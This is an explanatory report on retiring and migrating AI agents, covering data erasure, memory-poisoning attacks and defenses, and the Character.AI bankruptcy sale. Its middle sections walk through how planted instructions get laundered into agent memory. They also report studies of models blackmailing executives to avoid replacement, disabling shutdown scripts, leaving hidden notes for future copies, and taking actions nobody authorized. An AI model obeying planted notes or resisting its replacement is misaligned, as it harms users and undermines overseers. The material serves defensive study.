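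Later changes to a model can also undo unlearning. Companies often compress models by storing each number with fewer bits. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports that compression to four bits, but not to eight, brought back content that a model had seemed to forget when tested at full precision. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their private data, so the effect depends on the material and the method. A provider should therefore test the version it runs. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing data across several independent agents and keeping it removed through later updates are both unsolved problems.

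### The right to erasure and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay." The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests. The right applies on any of six grounds:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws the consent on which the processing relied, and no other legal basis remains.
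- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data from a child through an online service.

Someone retiring an agent could usually rely on one of the first two. Unlike the right to data portability, the right to erasure also covers inferences about them.

Under five exceptions, a company may keep data, but only to the extent necessary for freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or official task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair; or legal claims. For example, a dispute over one grocery order doesn't justify keeping a year of conversations about the customer's health.

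The law is less settled for trained models. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so authorities have to judge each model individually. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK regulator acknowledges that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

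California's privacy law gives consumers a narrower right to have a business delete information it collected from them. Since 2025, the law has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it.

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI denied 12,728 of them (1.7%), for reasons such as being unable to verify the account. It completed the rest "in whole or in part," so the figures don't show how many requests led to full deletion.

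### Records that someone still needs

Deleting everything can hurt the person who asks for it. If Maria deletes her chats while the $300 refund is still open, she may lose her only copy of what the store promised. If her agent ordered the wrong item, its history may be the best evidence of whether she had approved the purchase. She can save the messages first. She can also use another GDPR right, restriction of processing, to have a company keep data she needs for a legal claim without using it for anything else.

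Tax law may require a store to keep an invoice after the customer's agent is gone, and a company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve evidence. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had already chosen to delete. Those users weren't parties to the case. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. Deletion promises usually make an exception for legal requirements, as OpenAI's do, but users can't predict when the exception will apply. Retained data could also pass to a buyer if the provider fails.

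There are four main compromises:

| Compromise | How it works | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate retention periods | The provider keeps orders and approvals while a dispute is possible, and deletes conversations sooner | Readable records until the longer period ends |
| Redaction | The provider keeps the record but replaces the address with a marker | Dates, amounts and other details that may still identify Maria |
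| Restriction | The provider sets the data aside and uses it only for a claim or legal duty | All the data, readable by authorized staff |
| Destroyed encryption keys | The provider encrypts the data and later destroys the key | Scrambled data and any readable copies elsewhere |

Separate retention periods suit a shopping agent best, since a dispute rarely requires more than the order, the price, the approval and the related messages. They work only if the provider stores those items apart from the rest of the conversation. Redaction is riskier because it may remove a detail that matters, such as the address in a dispute over a parcel sent to the wrong house.

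### Destroying the keys

Destroying a key can make old backups unreadable without finding each one, provided they contain only encrypted data. Giving every item its own key isn't enough, because destroying the key to a message leaves the agent's notes about it readable. Ameur and colleagues designed a system that links the keys:

1. Each message gets its own key.
2. When the model writes a note, the system computes the note's key from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it.
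3. When the user asks to forget a message, the system destroys its ability to compute that message's key.
4. The system can then no longer compute the key of any note based on the message, or of any note based on those notes.

The researchers tested this on ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, assuming that an attacker would later steal every file and the current keys. The attacker could recover 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own key, and none when the keys were linked.

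The drawback is that the system also destroys notes that merely came from the same batch of messages. If a user forgets a random share *p* of their messages, and a note depends on *f* messages, then:

Chance that the note survives ≈ (1 − *p*)^*f*

If a user deletes 1% of their messages, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 has only a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked through four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost notes from the remaining messages restored the agent's accuracy.

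Destroying linked keys doesn't remove the secret from a trained model, from another message that repeats it, or from a copy someone made before the deletion. The files still show that a deleted item existed and how many notes depended on it. The provider also has to destroy the key properly. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable, so they recommend keeping keys in dedicated secure hardware.

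### What anyone can check

Maria can test an agent she plans to retire by telling it an invented fact, such as the name of a childhood pet she never had. She then deletes everything, waits until the provider's deletion deadline has passed, and asks for the pet's name in a new chat. If the agent gives the name, the deletion failed. Otherwise, the data may be gone, or the agent may have failed to retrieve it. Because the fact is invented, she doesn't have to type her address into the system again.

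This test requires a working account. After deleting it, she can still use her GDPR right of access to ask what data the company holds about her. Keeping the email address she signed up with will help, since the company has to verify who she is. The reply will omit data that the company can no longer connect to her, and it may miss other data if the company doesn't search thoroughly. Data on a home robot or an old laptop needs a separate check.

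An auditor with access to the provider's systems can also plant facts in test accounts, delete the accounts, and then search the databases, index files, logs and a restored backup for those facts. Chakraborttii and colleagues' system also produces a signed record each time it destroys a key. The record is useful evidence of when the deletion happened, but it can't rule out a second copy of the data or the key.

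Trained models are harder to audit because the provider could create the evidence itself. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, judged eleven unlearning methods on whether the model forgot the data, kept its other abilities, avoided revealing what it had unlearned, and gave the provider evidence to show the user. None did all four. Their proposed fix trains the model to produce a clear signal that it has unlearned the data. The fix also uses the original model to draft answers and blocks any that contain the forgotten material. The original model still holds the data, so the provider could pass this audit without having erased it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) also warns that a dishonest provider can secretly keep data and still pass a verification check. Hu and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine a model's internals because testing its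 answers isn't enough.

Regulators have the strongest powers. EU data protection authorities can demand access to a company's data, premises and equipment, order it to erase data, and fine it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case alleging that Everalbum, a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos.

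## What are the safety risks when one agent inherits another's memory?

An agent that inherits another's notes usually has to judge them by their text alone. A note may record something the user said, the old agent's guess, or a claim copied from a stranger's web page, and these can look alike. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that moving a memory can change what it is allowed to influence, even if the text stays the same. A note that once shaped a chatbot's suggestions may end up guiding an agent that can spend money.

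### Planted instructions

Memory poisoning usually takes four steps:

1. An attacker puts an instruction in something the agent will read for its user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. The agent saves the instruction as a note.
3. A routine summary rewrites the note as a fact about the user and drops its source.
4. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the note for a related task and follows it.

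The third step makes the attack hard to detect. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that recommends a workflow and a summary that records that workflow as the user's own. In one test, attacks succeeded 93% of the time with or without a filter for injected instructions, because the summary contained no suspicious wording for the filter to find.

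Companies already try to plant memories in assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to influence assistants' memories, from 31 companies, including some in health and finance. The companies hid the attempts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. A click opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to summarize a page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft didn't report how many attempts worked, and it could no longer reproduce some earlier ones in its own assistant, Copilot. A planted memory would be easy to miss when it passes to a new agent, because "trusts this site for health advice" reads like an ordinary preference.

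Other attacks could do more damage. In a scenario that Microsoft bases on flaws reported by security researchers, an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions but doesn't act on them at first. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, the assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving the user's schedule. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a planted memory could cause a robot to keep repeating the same unsafe movement.

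Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage of such attacks on six models. An attack has to pass all of them:

Chance of success ≈ chance of saving the note × chance of retrieving it × chance of acting on it

The table gives their results for three models when the attacker wanted the agent to take some action and the later task was on a related topic. A separate program managed the memory. The last two columns show products of the measured rates.

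| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Whole attack | Note already in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | 76% |

Sonnet's protection came almost entirely from the first stage; once a planted note was in its memory, it was not much safer than the others. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of planted items, and 2% later caused a wrong action. Llama 4 Maverick saved all of them, and 93% caused a wrong action.

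An import could therefore bypass the new agent's best defense, because the old agent has already decided what to save. Anthropic's import prompt, which Willison published, tells the old assistant not to omit any entries, so it would export a planted one too. The user then pastes the list into their own message, which the new assistant has reason to trust more than a web page. The importer might still reject a suspicious entry.

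No study appears to have tested whether a planted memory survives export from one company's assistant and import into another's. The closest evidence comes from tests in which the harmful memory is already in place. *AgentCanary* (2026) gave twelve models memories with risks planted in them, and most models usually accepted them. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the rest. In one *MemSecBench* (2026) case, handover documents for a community event contain a bad rule that lets the agent share volunteers' names without asking them again. The test checks whether the agent saves the rule and later follows it against the current policy.

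An old note can still be unsafe. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that planted memories kept working after up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated and deleted memories. Planted memories can also multiply. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* and found all of them vulnerable. If an agent follows a planted note and then records what it did, its memory holds a second copy, so a user who deletes the original before a move may still export the copy.

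### Permission that nobody gave

Suppose Maria's old assistant noted that she always approves grocery payments. The note described her habits fairly, but it didn't authorize anything. The new assistant has its own access to her payment account, and after reading the note, it may conclude that it doesn't need to ask her before paying.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether models can tell if a remembered claim came from the user. They wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim, such as where the user lives, stated by the user in one and by a source with no authority to state it in the other. They then gave seven models a memory that kept the claim but not its source, along with a task that depended on the claim. Without the source, the models in effect could not distinguish the two cases. They took the action in 50.3% of cases where the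 user had never authorized it and 49.4% of cases where the user had.

Adding the source to the note's wording lowered unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. Also adding a separate, correct label for the claim's authority lowered them to 2.7%. Real memory systems often lose this information. Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations sometimes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination saved none of the claims that lacked authority.

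An agent's memory can also come to contain a permission that nobody gave, even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may spend up to $6,000 on lunches from one supplier. An accounting record lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The model updating the memory mistakes this for a change to the permission, and the agent later orders $6,000 of refreshments that nobody approved.

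Errors like this depended heavily on how the model built the memory. The table averages results for purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks.

| How the model wrote the memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Text, updated after each session | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
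| Structured records, updated after each session | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three sessions | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Personal agents' memories are usually updated as they go, which is the riskier method, and structuring the memory did not help on its own. When a structured memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the agent took that action in 99.0% of trials. After researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the agent took the action in 1 of 390 trials.

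Switching to a new model does little to prevent these mistakes. Cerruti and colleagues gave the same memories to two different models, and their rates of unauthorized action differed by less than one percentage point in each field. When the researchers fed the agent's own action logs back into its memory, the models created 171 permission records based only on those logs, compared with four in a control group. In the same way, an agent could turn a year of approved grocery orders into a standing permission.

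Rebuilding the notes from the raw history just before a handover should remove many of these errors. In one small test, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the rebuild came last, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The successor should still ask Maria for new permissions and treat the old notes only as a record of what she used to allow.

### Private facts in the wrong setting

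Suppose Maria once asked her old assistant how to support her brother through a drinking problem. Her new assistant inherits that memory, and it also writes her work emails and organizes family dinners. If a cousin asks why her brother is missing a party, the assistant could mention his drinking in the reply it drafts. Her brother never agreed to the transfer, and he has no account where he could find or delete the memory.

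New America gives an example in which an agent helps someone find a physical therapist, then brings up that request while the person applies for disability accommodations. The example shows how information could leak from one task into another, but not how often this happens.

Two benchmarks have measured the problem with invented user profiles. *CIMemories*, by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave each user more than 100 personal facts, each appropriate to share in some tasks but not in others. The share of facts that GPT-5 disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, so a short trial of a new agent could miss the problem. In *PersistBench*, a 2026 study by Pulipaka and colleagues, 18 models had a median failure rate of 53% on tests of whether they would bring a memory into an unrelated subject. The researchers designed those tests to provoke failures,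 so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

The simplest defense is to transfer fewer memories. Maria can leave her brother's history out of the import, though she'll have to explain it again if she wants advice. She can also keep separate memories for work and home if the new service allows it.

### Old mistakes and old flattery

Inherited notes may have been wrong from the start, and migrating them often involves summarizing them at least once more, which can add errors. In *MemPoison*'s experiments, merging memories lowered the agent's accuracy from 93% to 81%, because the model combined related details or added claims that the originals didn't support.

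Other notes are out of date. Motwani cites a 2026 study by Hu and Ramachandran in which small open models relied on stale facts almost every time. Information about a memory's source helped larger models more than smaller ones. A successor can't tell from "Maria is training for a marathon" whether she ran it two years ago, so an export should at least include each note's date.

An old profile can also make a new agent too agreeable. A note that Maria is sure her café will succeed may lead the new agent to praise a weak business plan. *PersistBench* tested this too, and the median model failed 97% of the cases in which a stored memory could lead it to reinforce the user's bias, though these cases were also designed to be difficult. Even so, someone who changes assistants partly to get a second opinion should consider not transferring notes about their beliefs and how they like to receive feedback.

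### Missing warnings

A migration can also lose the instructions that kept the old agent safe. Cerruti and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an owner had told an email agent to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it compressed its working context, and it deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review. This happened without a change of model or owner, so a handover to another company's agent offers at least as many chances to lose such an instruction.

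Records of withdrawn permissions are especially easy to lose. In the cybersecurity tasks, most false permissions arose because the model failed to save a legitimate change, which left an old permission active. Telling the model to record only properly approved permissions raised unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the system rejected more of its updates as malformed.

Some protections, such as parental controls, are account settings, so copying an agent's memory to another product doesn't turn them on. Before a child uses the new agent, a parent should set up the controls again and check that the new product has the child's correct age.

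A record of someone's suicidal thoughts or eating disorder could help a successor recognize a warning sign in an otherwise ordinary request for diet advice, but it is also among the most harmful information to leak. The person it describes should decide whether to transfer it. A short instruction such as "don't suggest calorie targets" may provide much of the protection without including the history. Nobody appears to have measured how often parental settings or crisis information are lost when people change assistants.

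### Could an agent resist its own replacement?

An agent being retired often writes the notes its successor inherits. If it tried to avoid replacement, it could leave out useful information or plant instructions in those notes.

Laboratory tests have produced related behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional business. Each model learned that it would soon be replaced and found evidence that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported the same year that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown.

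In a case closer to a handover, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it.

These settings were very artificial. The blackmail test put the threat and the compromising facts in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The tests show that models could behave this way under pressure, but they don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary retirements.

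According to Anthropic, Claude models since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, have not resorted to blackmail in that test. This is only partly reassuring, because newer models may recognize a well-known test. Further training could also change the behavior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 training sets that looked ordinary but gave a small model one of eight unexpected behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. Many also affected larger models. Machine learning researchers who read some of these sets predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

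A personal agent's notes are much more likely to contain accidental errors than sabotage. A simple precaution against both is to export the raw history and the notes before discussing the retirement with the agent, then check its final summary against them.

### Which defenses work, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tested several defenses on agents that keep the same memory system. The table shows how well they worked and how they affected ordinary use.

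| Defense | Effect on harmful actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model where each memory came from (Motwani) | Attack success fell to 0–1% for four models, but stayed at 15% and 67% for two others | Up to 30 points fewer requests completed without asking the user |
| Have software enforce those labels (Motwani) | No attacks succeeded on five models; 5% did on the sixth | 3 to 14 points fewer requests completed without asking |
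| Keep only permissions whose every source had authority (Cerruti and colleagues) | Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% | Legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2% |
| Have the model record each change and let a program update the permissions (Cerruti and colleagues) | Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3% | Legitimate actions fell from 93.0% to 68.6% |
| Tell the model, with optimized instructions, not to save memories from outside content (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Planted notes fell to zero for Claude and Gemini, but a revised attack still planted 65% on Kimi K2.6 | No harm to ordinary requests to save something |

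Enforcing labels gave the best balance. In Motwani's version, software marks what the user says as trusted and what the agent learns from outside documents as untrusted, and it never merges the two. Before an untrusted note can trigger a payment or a message, the agent has to ask the user. It then keeps the answer as the user's own statement.

The agent had to ask the user one question for each outside fact it came to rely on. Each simulated user made 105 requests, 15 of which needed such a fact for the first time, so the agent completed the other 86% without asking. Showing labels without enforcing them was more annoying for users of cautious models. The system merged users' answers with untrusted notes, so the agent distrusted the answers and asked again. About half of Gemini's questions were about details the user had already supplied.

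Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. When the simulated user accepted half of the bad requests, the attack success rate for Llama rose to 15%. Motwani didn't test real users, who may approve more carelessly after seeing many prompts.

Migration makes these defenses harder to apply, because they rely on records made by the platform that saw the original source. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a source-checking gate blocked every unauthorized high-risk action as long as those records were intact. A pasted list of memories has no such records, and a system that trusts whatever the user types would label the whole list as trusted, including anything an attacker had planted. The new provider should instead mark every imported note as unconfirmed.

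It could also keep the imported memories separate from what the user tells the new agent directly. Cisco reports that Anthropic made a related change to Claude Code after Cisco's researchers showed that a poisoned memory file could make the agent recommend insecure practices. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, the instructions that a model gives the most weight. The agent can still read the memories, but they influence it less.

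*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter defense: limiting trusted memory to structured entries with little authority. For example, a field that accepts only a shoe size can't hold an instruction to forward invoices. But this format also excludes some of the detail that makes a personal agent useful, such as Maria's reasons for avoiding a certain shop.

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's memory and delete anything they don't remember creating. This advice is hard to follow at a handover because ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked, as Dash and colleagues found, so a user who applied the rule strictly would delete nearly everything. Reviewing memories one at a time can also miss an attack. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planted memories that look harmless individually and cause damage only when the agent retrieves them together.

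Recording the source of each note makes it possible to repair the memory later. Motwani told the system to remove everything that came from malicious documents. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the planted items it had saved remained, depending on the model, but none remained when it had those records. The test didn't measure how many good memories the system also removed.

Staged trust combines several of these defenses by giving imported notes more influence as the user confirms them. Nobody has yet tested it on a real migration. For the first few weeks, Maria's new agent might use its predecessor's notes to draft messages and suggest groceries. Before it first sends money or shares information based on a note, it would show her the note and ask whether it is still right. She wouldn't have to review hundreds of entries on the first day, and she would never have to check the ones the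 agent doesn't use.

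## Who gets the memories when the company fails?

When an AI company goes bankrupt, its users' conversations can be among the assets it sells to pay its debts. The most complete test of this so far is Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters as friends, romantic partners or advisers. As of December 6, 2026, a new company backed by an investment firm had won the auction for the app and its adult users' chats, but the court had not yet approved the sale.

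Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the app had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it. At least seven families had sued the company over suicides or other harm that they blamed on its chatbots.

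### What the company put up for sale

Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology, but the license would not have kept the app running. The company offered everything else separately, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the second part included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat is linked to a user profile and an IP address, which can reveal the user's rough location. Character.AI had also given risk scores to users it flagged. A buyer would therefore get the chats and some of what the company had inferred from them.

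Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the 21 million figure to a complaint by Kentucky, which cited the company's records. The figure counts accounts created, so the US total can exceed the number of active users worldwide. Millions of these accounts probably belong to people who no longer use the app and may not know that it is for sale.

### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

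US bankruptcy law gathers a failed company's property into an "estate" for the benefit of its creditors, and courts treat customer data as part of it. A sale of that data then goes through several steps:

1. The company proposes a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which requires notice and a hearing. It often starts with a "stalking horse," a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction.
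2. The court checks the privacy policy that was in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. If that policy didn't prohibit giving personal information to unaffiliated companies, the Code's special privacy rules don't apply.
3. If the policy did prohibit it, the company can sell the information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or with the court's specific approval.
4. Before giving that approval, the court has to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, chooses this independent expert. The ombudsman advises the court on what customers could lose or gain and on less harmful alternatives, but doesn't decide the case.
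5. The judge considers the circumstances and can approve the sale only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws, such as state privacy laws.

The judge can also refuse the sale or approve it with conditions, such as excluding certain chats, making the buyer follow the old privacy policy, or requiring users' consent before their data moves.

The second step gives a struggling company a reason to rewrite its policy before it files for bankruptcy. Character.AI updated its policy on July 1 while trying to sell its assets, so the US Trustee wanted the court to see earlier versions and find out how the company had told users about the changes.

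The Code's definition of personal information also predates chatbots. It covers items such as names, home addresses and email addresses, plus other details that, when linked to one of those items, would identify a person or help someone contact them. Months of conversation can identify someone without a name, as Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley, but a buyer could argue that a chat about an eating disorder falls outside this definition once the name and email address are removed.

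### Toysmart and 23andMe

Congress added the ombudsman rules in 2005, after a dispute over Toysmart, an online toy store in which Disney held a majority stake. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, but tried to sell it when the company failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have limited any sale to a family-oriented business that bought the whole website and followed the old policy. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed.

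The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. An ombudsman reviewed the sale, and more than two dozen states went to court to stop the company from selling genetic data without customers' consent. That June, a judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. The nonprofit agreed to follow the existing privacy policies and honor deletion requests, but the judge did not require each customer's permission.

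Toysmart's customers lost nothing when its customer list was destroyed. Character.AI's users would lose more if their chat history were destroyed, because their characters need it to continue a relationship. 23andMe is the closer precedent, since its customers also wanted continued access to their records. That case also shows that a court may accept a buyer's binding promises in place of individual consent.

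### The request for an ombudsman

On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale of Character.AI had to address child safety and privacy, and reserved the right to object later. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the coalition set nine conditions for a buyer, including honoring users' opt-outs. The attorneys general also worried that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. In 2025, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

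The US Trustee asked for an ombudsman on October 27 and called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous." Parts of the policy let the company disclose personal information, including when it sold the business. But when users asked whether their chats were private, the chatbot replied that it would keep them confidential. One reply quoted in the filing was "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

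Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). If the court agreed, the special privacy rules wouldn't require an ombudsman. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but didn't order it.

The court later ordered the appointment, and on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction, the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her task covers chats, accounts and AI-related assets, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows which data went into the models.

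### A contract with few duties to users

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million plus some liabilities. The LLC had been formed the day before, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge let the bid open the auction only if Character.AI named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

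*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract signed on November 16 as favoring the buyer. It required a court order that would move the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protect the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterward.

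In late November, 42 attorneys general objected that those terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests and resell the data without telling users. They said state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. They also cited the federal law that requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares information about a child under 13. If the court finds that the privacy policy prohibited the transfer, these arguments fall under the fifth step of the bankruptcy process. If it finds that the policy permitted the transfer, that step doesn't apply, and the states would have to argue that these laws bind the company independently of it.

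Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge," according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. This overstates the law, since a judge can impose obligations on a buyer, but it is a fair criticism of the November contract.

### What changed at the auction

The company announced the results on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash figure in the table comes from Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

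| | Consumer platform | Disney's license |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bidder | Smirks and Pangs | Disney Worldwide Services |
| Price | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |
| What the bidder gets | The app, website, brand, AI models, and adults' accounts and chats | A permanent, non-exclusive license to some intellectual property, and certain legal claims |
| Effect on users | The service would continue under a new owner | The license alone would not keep the service running |

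The biggest change for users is that, according to the company, no accounts of under-18 users or their associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. This meets part of the states' main demand, but it leaves several gaps:

- The 2.1 million figure counts users who gave an age under 18. A child who claimed to be an adult could still be in the data that moves, unless the company's age checks caught the lie.
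- Someone who joined at 15 and is now 19 has an adult's account that contains a child's conversations. The states wanted those excluded too.
- The company didn't explain what it would do with the accounts it leaves out. Until it deletes them, the bankrupt company still holds them.
- A backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if the first deal fails. The company's promise about minors' data covers only the deal with Smirks and Pangs.

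The AI models are also part of the sale. Character.AI says it trains models on users' interactions, so leaving a child's chats out of the sale doesn't remove what a model may have learned from them. Besides the Everalbum settlement, Jones cites a 2022 case in which the FTC required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms developed from data on children under 13. A similar order could leave the buyer without the models that shape how the characters talk and behave.

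The sale hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals around December 31. The court could still change the terms or reject them.

### Keeping the companion, exposing the chats

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Its best argument is that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which could spare someone attached to a character a painful loss. By contrast, when Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, ran out of money, it had no new owner ready to keep the robots working.

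The states' best argument is that users didn't knowingly agree to this. The company's privacy policy said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," and its chatbots promised confidentiality. A clause about selling the business is poor notice by comparison. It may still satisfy bankruptcy law, where the test is what the policy prohibited when the company filed, not whether users understood it.

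Suppose a woman has spent two years telling an AI character about her marriage when the company that runs it fails. If a buyer gets both the model and her chats, the character can continue their conversations, but a company she didn't choose also holds everything she said. Her secrets are safer if the buyer gets only the model, but the character then has no record of what she told it. Removing her name from the chats wouldn't solve this, because the service has to link them to her account to use them.

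People who left the app long ago get no benefit from keeping a character available, but their old chats would still move to the new owner. Saubestre argues that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. The court could apply that rule by requiring the old company to keep each user's history locked until the user logs in and agrees to move it, and to delete any histories still locked after a deadline. This would give the buyer less data without interrupting the service for people who still want it.

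It is less clear what would bind the buyer afterward. Saubestre told Smalley in October that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. The states read the later contract as freeing the buyer from that policy. The company now says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high safety and privacy standards. Users would be much better protected if the judge wrote specific duties into the sale order, because states could then enforce them.

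### What users can do before the sale closes

Users who want to keep their chats should save a copy before the planned closing date of December 31. This matters most for users under 18, because their accounts won't move. Users can ask the company for their data and save the most important conversations by hand in case the data arrives late. Anyone who wrote their own character can also copy its description and greeting into another service, though the character will behave differently on a different model.

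Users who don't want the buyer to have their chats should request deletion now and keep the confirmation. Bankruptcy doesn't cancel existing rights to erasure, and using them before the sale is safer than relying on a buyer whose duties are still in dispute. Deleting the app leaves the account and its history on the company's servers.

Anyone who might bring a legal claim over a chatbot's behavior should save the conversations and speak to a lawyer before deleting them. The same applies to parents whose child used the app.

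## What happens when the retired agent is a home robot?

When a home robot's service ends, the machine stays in the house. It may no longer talk or move but still store a map of the rooms, a Wi-Fi password and pictures of the people who lived with it.

Most home robots keep some of their memory on the robot and some on the maker's servers. Fast reactions such as avoiding a chair run on the robot, while conversation and the user's profile often depend on the cloud. Some products keep more of their functions than others after the servers close. When Vorwerk shut down the cloud service for its Neato vacuum cleaners in 2025, owners lost the app but could still start a cleaning run with the button, a fallback that robots built for conversation don't have.

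Several people usually share a home robot, including some who never agreed to it. Its microphone picks up visitors as well as the family, and if the robot can't tell voices apart, a cousin's remark may end up in a child's profile. When one person deletes the robot's memory, everyone else in the house loses it too.

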